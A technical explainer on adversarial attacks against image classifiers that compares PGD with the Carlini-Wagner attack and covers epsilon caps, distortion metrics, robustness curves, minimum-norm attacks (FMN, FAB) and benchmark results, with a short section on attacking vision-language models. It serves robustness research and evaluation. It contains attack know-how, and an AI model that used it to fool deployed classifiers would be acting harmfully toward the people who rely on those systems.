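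### Why PGD continues after the label has changed

Seven steps of PGD made the ordinary network misclassify nearly all the pictures, and 13 more steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. The later steps could therefore only raise the loss on most pictures, because the network already misclassified them.

PGD continues past the decision boundary because cross-entropy keeps rising there. With two classes, the loss is 0.69 at the boundary, where the true class has a probability of one half. It rises to 4.6 when that probability falls to 1% and to 9.2 at 0.01%. The loss increases as much between 1% and 0.01% as it does between near certainty in the right answer and 1%.

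Unlike the Carlini-Wagner objective, PGD's has no distance term to reward smaller perturbations. PGD allows any distortion up to ε without penalty and none beyond it. Under a cap of 8 grey levels, perturbations of one level and eight levels are equally acceptable, and the better one is whichever produces the higher loss.

Stopping at the first wrong answer would not make PGD a minimum-distortion attack either, because the random start already uses much of the budget. Under a cap of 8 grey levels, uniform random noise has a root-mean-square size of 4.6 grey levels, and at least one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture will almost certainly change by very close to 8. PGD removes this noise only where doing so raises the loss.

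The extra harm is useful in training. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the point of highest loss in S gives a direction in which to change the weights so that the worst-case loss falls. A picture that the network only just gets wrong is generally not that point. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's smoothness conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

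### Where the values of epsilon come from

The appearance of a PGD image depends heavily on ε, and little perceptual research supports the usual values. Mądry and colleagues write that, for images, they chose S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity. They describe the L-infinity ball as a natural choice that others had already studied, and leave richer measures of similarity to future work. Their paper reports no test with human viewers to support an ε of 0.3 on MNIST or 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10.

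The MNIST cap of 0.3 makes more sense as a property of the dataset than as a limit on visibility, since it allows visible changes of 76 grey levels. The digits are nearly pure white on pure black. If an attack darkens the strokes from 1 to 0.7 and lightens the background from 0 to 0.3, a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. The adversarially trained network had learned something close to this. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, and these acted as thresholds on individual pixels. Its accuracy dropped sharply once ε went slightly above 0.3.

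A cap above 0.5 makes reliable classification impossible. Every valid pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square, from which no classifier or person can recover the original class. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7. The network in that paper had been tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which evidently failed to find this attack, although anyone could construct it by hand.

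An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε can erase any edge across which brightness changes by 2ε or less, by darkening the brighter side and lightening the darker one. Even a cap as small as 8/255 is enough to erase edges of up to 16 grey levels. Whether this alters the content depends on the image. It would barely affect a black digit on white paper, but it could remove the outline of a grey bird against a grey sky.

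The usual L-infinity cap for ImageNet is 4/255, which Huang and colleagues adopt as the standard of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. For L2 attacks, Scionis and colleagues give the reference caps as 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image, these caps change each value by about 2.3 and 2.0 grey levels, so they permit much less total change than the L-infinity caps of 8 and 4 grey levels.

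It makes sense to keep a leaderboard's cap because a new defence is easiest to compare with older ones at the same ε. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), a paper on reducing the compute needed for adversarial training, still uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But ease of comparison has no bearing on how the images look, and Scionis and colleagues call evaluation at a single ε arbitrary. Even the nominal value varies slightly, as RobustBench marks several entries whose creators used 0.031, or 7.9 grey levels, instead of 8/255.

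### Two attacks called "CW"

The tables of Mądry and colleagues include an attack labelled "CW", with a citation to Carlini and Wagner. It is not the attack that Carlini and Wagner published. The team took only the loss function, the gap between logits, and optimised it with PGD inside the ball of size ε. For an untargeted attack, that means:

minimise max( Z_y(x + δ) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ(x + δ), −κ ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

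This attack has no distance term and does not search over the constant c. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 46.8% of images correctly under 30 steps of this attack, compared with 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. On MNIST, with 40 steps of each, the figures were 94.0% and 93.2% respectively. A second version, "CW+", set the confidence parameter κ to 50, and the network classified 93.9% correctly.

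The result to look for with the capped version of the Carlini-Wagner attack is robust accuracy, rather than the average distortion used for the original attack. When κ = 0, the capped version's loss becomes flat once the network is wrong, and PGD stops moving. Because the loss has no distance term, nothing pulls the picture back towards the original, so it keeps all the distortion it has accumulated, including what remains of the random start. A "CW" row in a table of these results is therefore not evidence about the nearly invisible perturbations associated with the original attack.

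Many later papers follow this usage. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy after "40 PGD steps on the model's CW loss". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a "C&W" attack with 30 steps and a cap of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, keeps the original meaning and groups "C&W" with DeepFool among its L2 attacks. A "CW" entry with an L-infinity epsilon and a step count almost certainly refers to the capped attack, while one with average distortions or a search over c suggests the original.

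### Robust accuracy at 8/255 today

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two refined versions of PGD. An ordinarily trained network scores zero under AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists the 2017 defence at 44.04%, slightly below the 45.8% originally measured with PGD.

As of April 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. They still trained it on images made with ten-step PGD, but at a larger scale, with 300 million synthetic training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

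Some published figures are higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and ordinary networks, gives the best result as 75.28% under AutoAttack, for a modified version of the same network called MeanSparse. RobustBench also records a stronger attack that lowers this score to 73.10%, which puts MeanSparse second. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a network of a different design. RobustBench did not list that network in April 2026, so the figure is based on AutoAttack alone.

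*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a defence that makes random choices each time it classifies a picture. This figure does not belong in the same ranking because it was measured with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. RobustBench excludes such defences because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attacks tailored to them have frequently broken them. The best current figure for networks without randomness is therefore about 74% or 75%, depending on how much weight one gives a score tested only with AutoAttack.

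The 98 leading defended networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 53.4% robust accuracy at a cap of 8/255. They averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5%.

Perfect robust accuracy at a cap of 8/255 may be the wrong goal. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs that accuracy would level off at around 90% however large the networks became. They also estimate, from a small test with people, that about a tenth of the AutoAttack images no longer fit their original label. If so, attacks within this cap sometimes change what the image shows, and a network that then gives a different answer isn't necessarily wrong.

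PGD needs only a loss and its gradient with respect to the image, so it also works on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested untargeted PGD at several perturbation sizes on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models with publicly available weights. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it. The difference in accuracy loss was clearest at larger perturbations, so a test with one small epsilon could have missed much of it.

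## What the mathematics says about the size and shape of each perturbation

For a linear classifier, both attacks can be solved exactly in a few lines of algebra. Neural networks are not linear, but the linear case helps show which differences between the attacks follow from their definitions and which arise because networks are hard to search.

### The smallest change for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two classes, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. On some picture the true class leads by a margin m. A perturbation δ reduces the lead by

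w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

where the weight wᵢ is the rate at which the lead shrinks as pixel value i rises. At w·δ = m the picture lies on the decision boundary, and the slightest further step changes the answer. Assume for now that no pixel value is so close to 0 or 1 that clipping matters.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points in the same direction as w. The smallest L2 change is therefore m/‖w‖₂, and the perturbation that achieves it is mw/‖w‖₂². For the L-infinity norm, the corresponding limit is ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An attack reaches this limit by moving every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The smallest L-infinity change is therefore m/‖w‖₁.

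*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives both formulas and builds its attack from them. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves the general rule that, for any Lp norm with p of at least 1, the distance is the margin divided by the Lq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own margin and weights, and which one is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose one wrong class trails by 1 and depends on a single pixel with weight 10, while another trails by 1.5 and depends on four pixels with weight 5 each. The first is nearer in L2 distance (0.1 versus 0.15), but the second is nearer in L-infinity distance (0.075 versus 0.1), so an untargeted attack would end in a different class under each norm.

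### What the Carlini-Wagner objective returns

For two classes, the penalised problem becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m − w·δ, 0)

While some of the lead remains, the derivative is 2δ − cw, which is zero at δ = cw/2. This perturbation reduces the lead by c‖w‖₂²/2, so it reaches the boundary when c = 2m/‖w‖₂². If c is smaller, the best solution alters the picture without changing the predicted class. The solution stays at the boundary for all larger values of c, because going further would add distance without reducing the penalty.

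Suppose the picture has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, the margin is 1 and every weight has size 0.1. Then ‖w‖₂ is 5.54, ‖w‖₁ is 307.2 and the threshold is about 0.065:

| c | L2 norm of the perturbation | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.055 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.139 | 0.23 |
| 0.065 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.180 | 0 |

An L2 norm of 0.18 is enough, which is 0.83 grey levels on every value.

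The threshold does not measure distortion, and two pictures made with the same c can have very different distortions. Multiplying all the logits by 80 leaves every distance unchanged but divides the threshold by 80. Halving the weights while keeping the margin fixed doubles the distance and quadruples the threshold. Unsurprisingly, the best c varies widely in practice. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values, as expected from the formula if such training makes the logits less sensitive to the pixels.

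### What PGD returns

For a linear classifier, the single step of the fast gradient sign method is already the best perturbation under an L-infinity cap:

δ = ε · sign(w)

*Adversarial flows* (2024), a mathematical treatment of such attacks, includes a proof of this. PGD reaches the same perturbation from any random start, whereas Mądry and colleagues found that restarts on networks gave nearly perpendicular perturbations. With a cap of 8 grey levels and steps of 2, a value that starts at the wrong end of its range needs eight steps to reach the other end.

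In the example, PGD with a cap of 8/255 reduces the lead by 9.64, when a reduction of 1 would have been enough. The picture ends 8.64 score units beyond the boundary, and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 99.98%. The perturbation's L2 norm is 1.74, nearly ten times what the Carlini-Wagner attack needs. Because all the weights have the same size, the two perturbations have the same pattern and differ only in strength. PGD with a cap of 0.83 grey levels would return the Carlini-Wagner picture, and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 8.64 (and a large enough c) would return the PGD picture.

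Goodfellow and colleagues tried the signed step on a linear classifier, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. At an ε of 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They remark that the perturbation is the most damaging one possible under the cap but has no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

### Separating the norm from the budget rule

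The best-known version of the Carlini-Wagner attack uses the L2 norm, while PGD usually has an L-infinity cap. Comparing the two changes both the norm and the budget rule. Unequal weights make it possible to tell their effects apart. Suppose the classifier relies mainly on green, with a weight of 0.2 on each of the 1,024 green values and 0.05 on each red and blue value. The margin is still 1. Changes are in grey levels:

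| Attack | Each green value | Each red or blue value | L2 norm | Overshoot in score units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.147 | 0 |
| L2 cap of 0.5 | 3.76 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Smallest L-infinity change | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.180 | 0 |
| L-infinity cap of 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 | 8.6 |

The norm determines how an attack spreads the change over the image. Both L2 attacks change green four times as much as red or blue, while both L-infinity attacks change all three equally. The budget rule determines how large the change is. L2 PGD produces the same pattern as the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, but 3.4 times as strong.

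The L2 norm grows by a factor of 11.8 from the top row to the bottom row, the two that are usually compared. Changing the norm while still looking for the smallest change accounts for a factor of only 1.22, and enlarging the perturbation to fill the cap accounts for the remaining factor of 9.6. In general, the factor due to changing the norm is √n‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. It is 1 when all the weights have the same size and about 1.25 when they follow a bell curve, but it can be much larger when a few pixels have much larger weights than the rest.

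Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for these patterns on neural networks. They attacked 500 photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and computed ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂ for each perturbation. Scaling a perturbation does not change this ratio, so it measures only shape. In the green example, the ratio is 45.3 for the L2 attacks and 55.4 for the L-infinity attacks, which is the maximum for 3,072 values. On the networks, the ratio was also higher for L-infinity than for L2 under both budget rules. The L-infinity perturbations had many changes of similar size, whereas the L2 perturbations had a few large changes and many small ones.

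The loss and the optimisation method also affected the pattern. With one of the two methods Liang and colleagues tried, the logit gap left more values almost unchanged under an L2 cap than cross-entropy did. The gradient of cross-entropy weights every wrong class by its probability, while the gradient of the logit gap includes only the strongest wrong class. A comparison of L2 PGD and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack should therefore use the same loss for both to isolate the effect of the budget rule.

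A generous cap on distortion can leave the image partly undetermined. If the loss stops rising once an image is misclassified, every misclassified image within the cap is an equally good solution, and the search method determines which one the attack produces. A minimum-distortion problem can also have several solutions, but their perturbations are all the same size.

### Converting norms to grey levels and decibels

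Engineers often express the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure in decibels (dB) that is common in image compression. For pixel values between 0 and 1:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(√n / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher PSNR means a smaller pixel error, and doubling every change lowers it by 6 dB. If PGD changes every value by the maximum of 8/255, the RMS change is 8 grey levels and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 dB. Carlini and Wagner report a mean L2 norm of 0.33 for random targets on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to an RMS change of about 1.5 grey levels and a PSNR of about 44.5 dB.

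The rows marked "mean" in this table use mean L2 norms from the same experiments, and the other rows assume that the attack fills its cap:

| Dataset and perturbation | RMS change in grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner mean of 0.33 | 1.5 | 44.5 dB |
| CIFAR-10, L2 cap of 0.5 | 2.3 | 40.9 dB |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity cap of 8/255 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner mean of 0.96 | 0.5 | 54.6 dB |
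| ImageNet, L-infinity cap of 4/255 | 4 | 36.1 dB |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner mean of 1.76 | 16 | 24.0 dB |
| MNIST, L-infinity cap of 0.3 | 76.5 | 10.5 dB |

These values are illustrations, not measurements from actual pictures. They are calculated from the mean norm, so the true mean PSNR is at least as high as the figure in the table. For example, if half the pictures had a norm of 0.11 and half 0.55, the mean norm would still be 0.33, but the mean PSNR would be 47.1 dB.

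Changing every pixel value by the full cap gives the maximum distortion and therefore the minimum PSNR. The actual PSNR can be higher, because PGD may change some values by less than the cap and clipping keeps others from reaching it. The gap is largest on MNIST, where most pixels are already black and cannot get darker. The uniform random noise from which PGD starts has a PSNR of 34.8 dB at a cap of 8/255, so a finished image probably has a PSNR between 30 and 35 dB.

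The dataset can affect PSNR more than the attack does. Measured by PSNR, the average Carlini-Wagner digit is further from its original than a CIFAR-10 image that uses all of PGD's usual distortion budget. PSNR also doesn't reflect the shape of a perturbation, since it depends only on the L2 norm and the number of values.

### What carries over to neural networks

Many networks are piecewise linear because their hidden units use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides the space of possible pictures into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Croce and colleagues show when the linear formula gives the exact answer for such a network. They compute the distance to the decision boundary using the weights of the region that contains the picture. If this distance is no greater than the distance to the region's edge, it is the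 true minimum. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the minimum.

Ordinary training produces small regions, so the formula rarely gives the exact smallest perturbation. Croce and colleagues designed a training method that enlarges the regions, which let them compute the exact minimum for as many as 99% of the test pictures on one dataset. Croce and Hein note that finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard for networks in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

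DeepFool applies the linear formula at each step, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines why it can miss the smallest one and proposes a method that finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool does. The shortest L2 perturbation meets a smooth curved boundary at a right angle, just as it meets a linear one, but DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, whatever the angle.

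It is less clear how strongly a network's output curves between a picture and its adversarial version. Carlini and Wagner claimed that the target's logit rises in a nearly straight line, because it had a correlation above 0.9 with the position along the path for 1,000 test pictures from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since even y = x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1.

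The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found that at small values of ε the loss was often close enough to linear for a single signed step to come near PGD's result. At larger values, the perturbations agreed less and less with the gradient at the original image, and some pointed against it. On a network, therefore, an L2 PGD perturbation is generally not just a larger copy of the L2 Carlini-Wagner perturbation, because the extra budget can also change the pattern.

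### Are the penalised and constrained problems equivalent?

Carlini and Wagner write that their penalised problem is equivalent to the original one because, for some value of c, both have the same optimal solution. Part of this is easy to prove. The logit gap adds nothing to the penalised objective once the attack has succeeded, so the objective for a successful image is its squared distance. If the optimal solution for some c fools the network, no shorter perturbation can, because it would have had a lower objective. So every c whose optimal solution succeeds gives the same distortion, as in the linear table.

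It is less obvious that such a c exists. Suppose a picture has one pixel and the gap is (0.5 − δ)² until it closes at δ = 0.5. The optimal solution is then δ = 0.5c/(1 + c), which is less than 0.5 for every finite c. This happens because the gap flattens out as it approaches zero. In a ReLU network the logits are piecewise linear, so the gap cannot flatten out this way and a large enough c always works. The claim therefore holds for the kind of network that Carlini and Wagner mainly studied.

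This result would not hold in the same form if cross-entropy replaced the gap. In the linear example, the solution would then lie on the boundary only when c = 4m/‖w‖₂², or 0.13. A larger c overshoots the boundary, and at c = 1 the perturbation's L2 norm is 0.47 instead of 0.18.

The equivalence concerns optimal solutions, however, and gradient descent doesn't always find them. Carlini and Wagner got higher distortions when c was above 1, which is evidence of this because the optimal distortion stays the same once c is large enough. The proven minima on the small MNIST network are further evidence, since they are on average about 12% below the attack's L-infinity results. Szegedy and colleagues were more cautious about their own version, claiming an exact solution only for convex losses.

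### From smallest distances to the robustness curve

Suppose an ideal minimum-distortion attack has found the smallest distance dᵢ for every test picture, counting pictures that the network already gets wrong as zero. The robust accuracy at any cap then follows without another attack:

robust accuracy at ε = share of pictures with dᵢ > ε

Scionis and colleagues use this formula to define the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. Take two networks and five test pictures, with smallest L-infinity distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 11 grey levels on network A and 0, 6, 6, 7 and 7 on network B:

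| Cap in grey levels | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

One PGD run fills in one cell of the table. It shows whether each picture has an adversarial version within the cap, but not how far away the nearest one is, since PGD normally uses more distortion than it needs. A run at 4 grey levels would rank B first, and a run at 8 would rank A first. Tracing the whole curve with PGD requires repeating the attack at many caps.

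The average distortion, meaning the mean of the pictures' smallest distances, is the area under this curve, because each of the N pictures adds 1/N to the curve's height from zero up to its own distance. The area is 5.4 grey levels for A and 5.2 for B. Robust accuracy is the curve's height at a single point, and neither measure determines the other.

The distances can vary widely from picture to picture. On 88 CIFAR-10 pictures and an adversarially trained network, Liang and colleagues found a mean smallest L2 distance of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.69. They argue for reporting the distances themselves, because robust accuracy at a single preset cap discards this information.

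Real attacks can overestimate the distances, so the curve they produce, like the robust accuracy from PGD, is an upper bound on the true one. If every distance were 12% too long, the accuracy plotted at 9 grey levels would be the true accuracy at about 8. The minimum-distortion attack of Pintor and colleagues connects the two budget rules, since it is essentially PGD with a cap that adapts as the attack runs. The smallest distance is the smallest budget at which an ideal fixed-budget attack would succeed.

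A curve applies to only one norm. If the smallest L2 distance for a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.33, its smallest L-infinity distance can be anywhere from 0.33/√3,072 to 0.33, or 1.5 to 84 grey levels. Carlini and Wagner's mean L-infinity distortion for random targets on the same network was 0.013, or 3.3 grey levels. This is near the bottom of the range, as expected if the network responds to small changes spread over many pixels, but the L2 result alone is not enough to calculate it.

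## Measured comparisons: success rates, average distortion and whole curves

Papers often compare attacks in a table that lists each attack's success rate and sometimes its average distortion. When the table includes both Carlini-Wagner and PGD, the success rate is a suitable measure only for PGD, and the average distortion only for Carlini-Wagner. For example, a success rate of 100% for Carlini-Wagner and 54% for PGD at a cap of 8/255 wouldn't show that Carlini-Wagner is the stronger attack. Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide to evaluation that any attack with unlimited distortion should eventually succeed every time, if only by turning the picture into a genuine example of another class. A lower rate would mean that something had gone wrong with the search, so the informative result for Carlini-Wagner is how much distortion it needed.

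PGD's success rate at 8/255, by contrast, depends on how robust the network is, while its average distortion mostly reflects the cap the researcher chose. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the usual summary figures, success rate at a cap for attacks like PGD and median distortion for attacks like Carlini-Wagner, do not allow a direct comparison. Neither figure shows how the attack would have done at other budgets.

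### Which images enter the average

Adding a distortion column for both attacks creates a further problem, because researchers normally average distortion over successful images only. Suppose six photographs need changes of at least 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 and 14 grey levels in the L-infinity norm. An ideal minimum-distortion attack fools the network on all six. An ideal capped attack with a limit of 8 fools it on the first four. The average then depends on what goes into it:

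| What the researcher averages | Images | Mean, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-distortion attack, every success | 6 | 6.0 |
| PGD at a cap of 8, assuming it fills the cap | 4 | 8.0 |
| PGD at every cap from 1 to 8, smallest success per image | 4 | 3.0 |
| Minimum-distortion attack, same four images | 4 | 3.0 |

PGD and the minimum-distortion attack found the same smallest changes, but PGD's average distortion in the third row is half that of the minimum-distortion attack in the first row. The averages differ because PGD, whose distortion was capped, failed on the two hardest photographs, and its average leaves them out while the other includes them.

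This selection effect can make a better defence look worse. If a defence raises the fourth photograph's distance from 6 to 9, the mean in the first row rises to 6.5, as it should. But the mean in the third row falls from 3.0 to 2.0, because the photograph that became harder to attack is no longer included in the average.

The median is safer, as long as the researcher counts each failure as infinite distortion. In the original example, the median is 4.5 grey levels for both attacks. The median works only if the cap is high enough for the attack to fool the network on more than half of the images.

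The same effect can occur with minimum-distortion attacks when their search fails. Croce and Hein ran the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with an L-infinity cap. The mean distortion over successes was 1.76. With this attack, the network still classified 88.8% of the digits correctly at an L2 cap of 1, and 46.8% at a cap of 3. If the attack had succeeded on every digit, the robust accuracies at the five caps they tested would put the mean at 2.1 or more. A mean of 1.76 is therefore possible only if the attack found no adversarial image at any distance for at least a quarter of the digits. Such images existed, because another attack in the same test fooled the network on every digit by a distance of 2.5.

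Croce and Hein give no average distance for PGD because it does not try to minimise distance. They compare it with the other attacks by robust accuracy at stated caps on distortion, which has the same meaning for every attack and is calculated over all the images.

### The 2019 advice

Carlini and colleagues recommend much the same in their evaluation guide. For an attack without a cap on distortion, they advise reporting distortion, with the mean or median distance as the best single number. A researcher who wants a success rate can set a threshold afterwards and count every image beyond it as a failure, as long as the paper states the threshold. Their first choice is the whole curve of accuracy against distortion, extended until accuracy reaches zero.

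A minimum-distortion attack gives this curve directly. For a capped attack, the guide suggests a binary search over the cap for each image, which takes less computation than running the attack separately at every cap.

The curve also shows when an attack is broken. Success should never fall when the cap rises, because every perturbation that fits a small cap also fits a larger one. Accuracy should be no better than guessing at an L-infinity cap of 0.5, because the grey-square attack fits within that cap. For the L2 norm on MNIST, Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. A paper that reports a larger median distance for its defence must have used a failing attack.

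They also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half of the test pictures. If they succeed on the same half, the network's robust accuracy is 50%, but if they succeed on opposite halves, it is zero. The average success rate is 50% in both cases. Carlini-Wagner and PGD results can be more informative together than either alone, provided the researcher uses the same norm and cap for both and keeps the smaller distance for each picture.

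### Searching over epsilon

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes such a comparison, though it notes that it is "difficult to define a fair comparison" between the two families. The researchers ran an L2 version of PGD several times with different caps, from 1 to 6 on MNIST. They counted an image as a success if any run succeeded, and took the smallest distortion among its successful runs. For each attack, they then plotted the share of images that fooled the network at or below each distortion. Images on which an attack failed still count in the total, so they lower its curve at every distortion.

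The result was a surprise. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of the images, but PGD's mean L2 distortions were much lower:

| Attack | MNIST | ImageNet, Inception v3 | ImageNet, ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best of several caps | 1.71 | 1.80 | 3.63 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.49 | 4.91 | 9.84 |

The paper suggests that Adam, the optimiser inside the Carlini-Wagner attack, may handle the distance penalty badly, and it defends the comparison as fair because Carlini-Wagner used more computation. The attack's settings seem at least as likely a cause. Carlini and Wagner's own mean for untargeted attacks on Inception v3 was 0.32, one fifteenth of the figure in this later test. They used different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The later test started its search from c = 100 on ImageNet, and a high c makes the attack produce larger distortions than necessary.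 PGD was also at a disadvantage because it was limited to a few preset caps, which is why its curve rises in steps.

A finer search removes the steps. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues look for the smallest successful epsilon for each image, first by trying increasing values and then by binary search. Cinà and colleagues use a similar procedure. For the L-infinity norm, they start with a cap of one grey level and double it after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one cap that fails and one that succeeds. They then narrow the gap by repeatedly testing its midpoint.

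Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation for a photograph is 5.3 grey levels. The attack fails at caps of 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. Further runs at 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 narrow the range to between 5.25 and 5.3125. That makes ten runs, the number Cinà and colleagues allow. Their limit of 2,000 passes through the network covers all ten, so each run gets only about 100 steps.

The search also produces different images from ordinary PGD. For this photograph, ordinary PGD with a cap of 8 changes pixels by up to 8 grey levels, while the search ends with an image whose largest change is 5.3. A curve made in this way describes how close the adversarial images lie to the originals. It doesn't describe the images that PGD produces at its usual setting, so a low average distance in such a test is no evidence that those images look clean.

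### Moving the cap while the attack runs

Ten separate runs waste effort, because each starts again from nothing. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues adjusts the cap within a single run. Each step follows the gradient and projects the perturbation back onto the current cap, as in PGD. The attack then changes the cap for the next step:

after a success: ε ← min( (1 − γ)ε, ‖δ*‖ )

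after a failure: ε ← (1 + γ)ε

Here δ* is the smallest successful perturbation so far, and γ (gamma) is a small fraction that shrinks during the run. Suppose the cap is 8 grey levels, γ is 5% and the attack has just succeeded with a perturbation of size 7.4. The new cap is 7.4, because that is less than 95% of 8, which is 7.6. If the next step fails, the cap rises by 5% to 7.77, which gives the attack room to find a different way across the decision boundary. As γ shrinks, the cap settles near the smallest size that still lets the attack succeed. Until the first success, FMN sets the cap from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. DDN, an earlier attack by Rony and colleagues, adjusts its cap in a similar way but only for the L2 norm.

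Scionis and colleagues applied the rule to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. Their adaptation also starts from a linear estimate, shrinks the cap towards the best perturbation after a success and enlarges it after a failure. It scales the step size with the cap so the steps aren't too coarse when the cap is small. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial image so far.

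At each step these attacks solve PGD's problem, but over a whole run they solve Carlini and Wagner's. They need no constant c, because the projection controls the distortion directly. The final image lies close to the decision boundary, so it should have about as little unnecessary distortion as a Carlini-Wagner image. How an attack sets its distortion budget therefore affects the image's appearance more than whether the attack is classed as PGD.

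### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Croce and Hein, searches for the smallest change in a different way. At each step it approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, as DeepFool does. It then finds two valid points on that surface, the one nearest the current picture and the one nearest the original. The next picture is a weighted average of the two, pushed slightly past the surface. Including the original keeps the search from drifting away from it, and such drift is DeepFool's main weakness.

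Whenever an image fools the network, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. After the last step, it searches the line between the original and the best adversarial image for a closer point that still fools the network.

In the test where FAB beat Carlini-Wagner on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Croce and Hein also ran PGD, with 100 random starts and a tuned step size. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the networks and L2 caps, and again without the MNIST network on which Carlini-Wagner had so many failures:

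| Attack | All six networks | Without that MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 45.09% | 40.85% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 44.94% | 42.95% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 35.57% | 39.57% |

A lower figure means a stronger attack. Most of FAB's lead comes from one of the six networks. Without that network, the gap between FAB and Carlini-Wagner shrinks from 9.5 percentage points to 1.3, and Carlini-Wagner moves ahead of PGD.

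Carlini-Wagner and PGD are also nearly tied in the first column only because large differences on individual networks happened to cancel out in the average. On the awkward MNIST network, with an L2 cap of 3, accuracy was 46.8% under Carlini-Wagner and 13.4% under PGD. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks, with an L2 cap of 1.25, it was 12.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 33.2% under PGD.

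FAB uses the direction of the gradient but not its size, so a defence that changes the gradient's size is less likely to make it fail. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits, whose robust accuracy appeared to be 90.2% under PGD at 8/255. When they divided all the logits by a million, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the accuracy under PGD fell to 12.9%. It fell to 2.5% with larger steps and to 0.3% under FAB. The large logits had hidden the gradient, as they did in defensive distillation, so the first PGD result had little to do with the distance to the nearest adversarial image.

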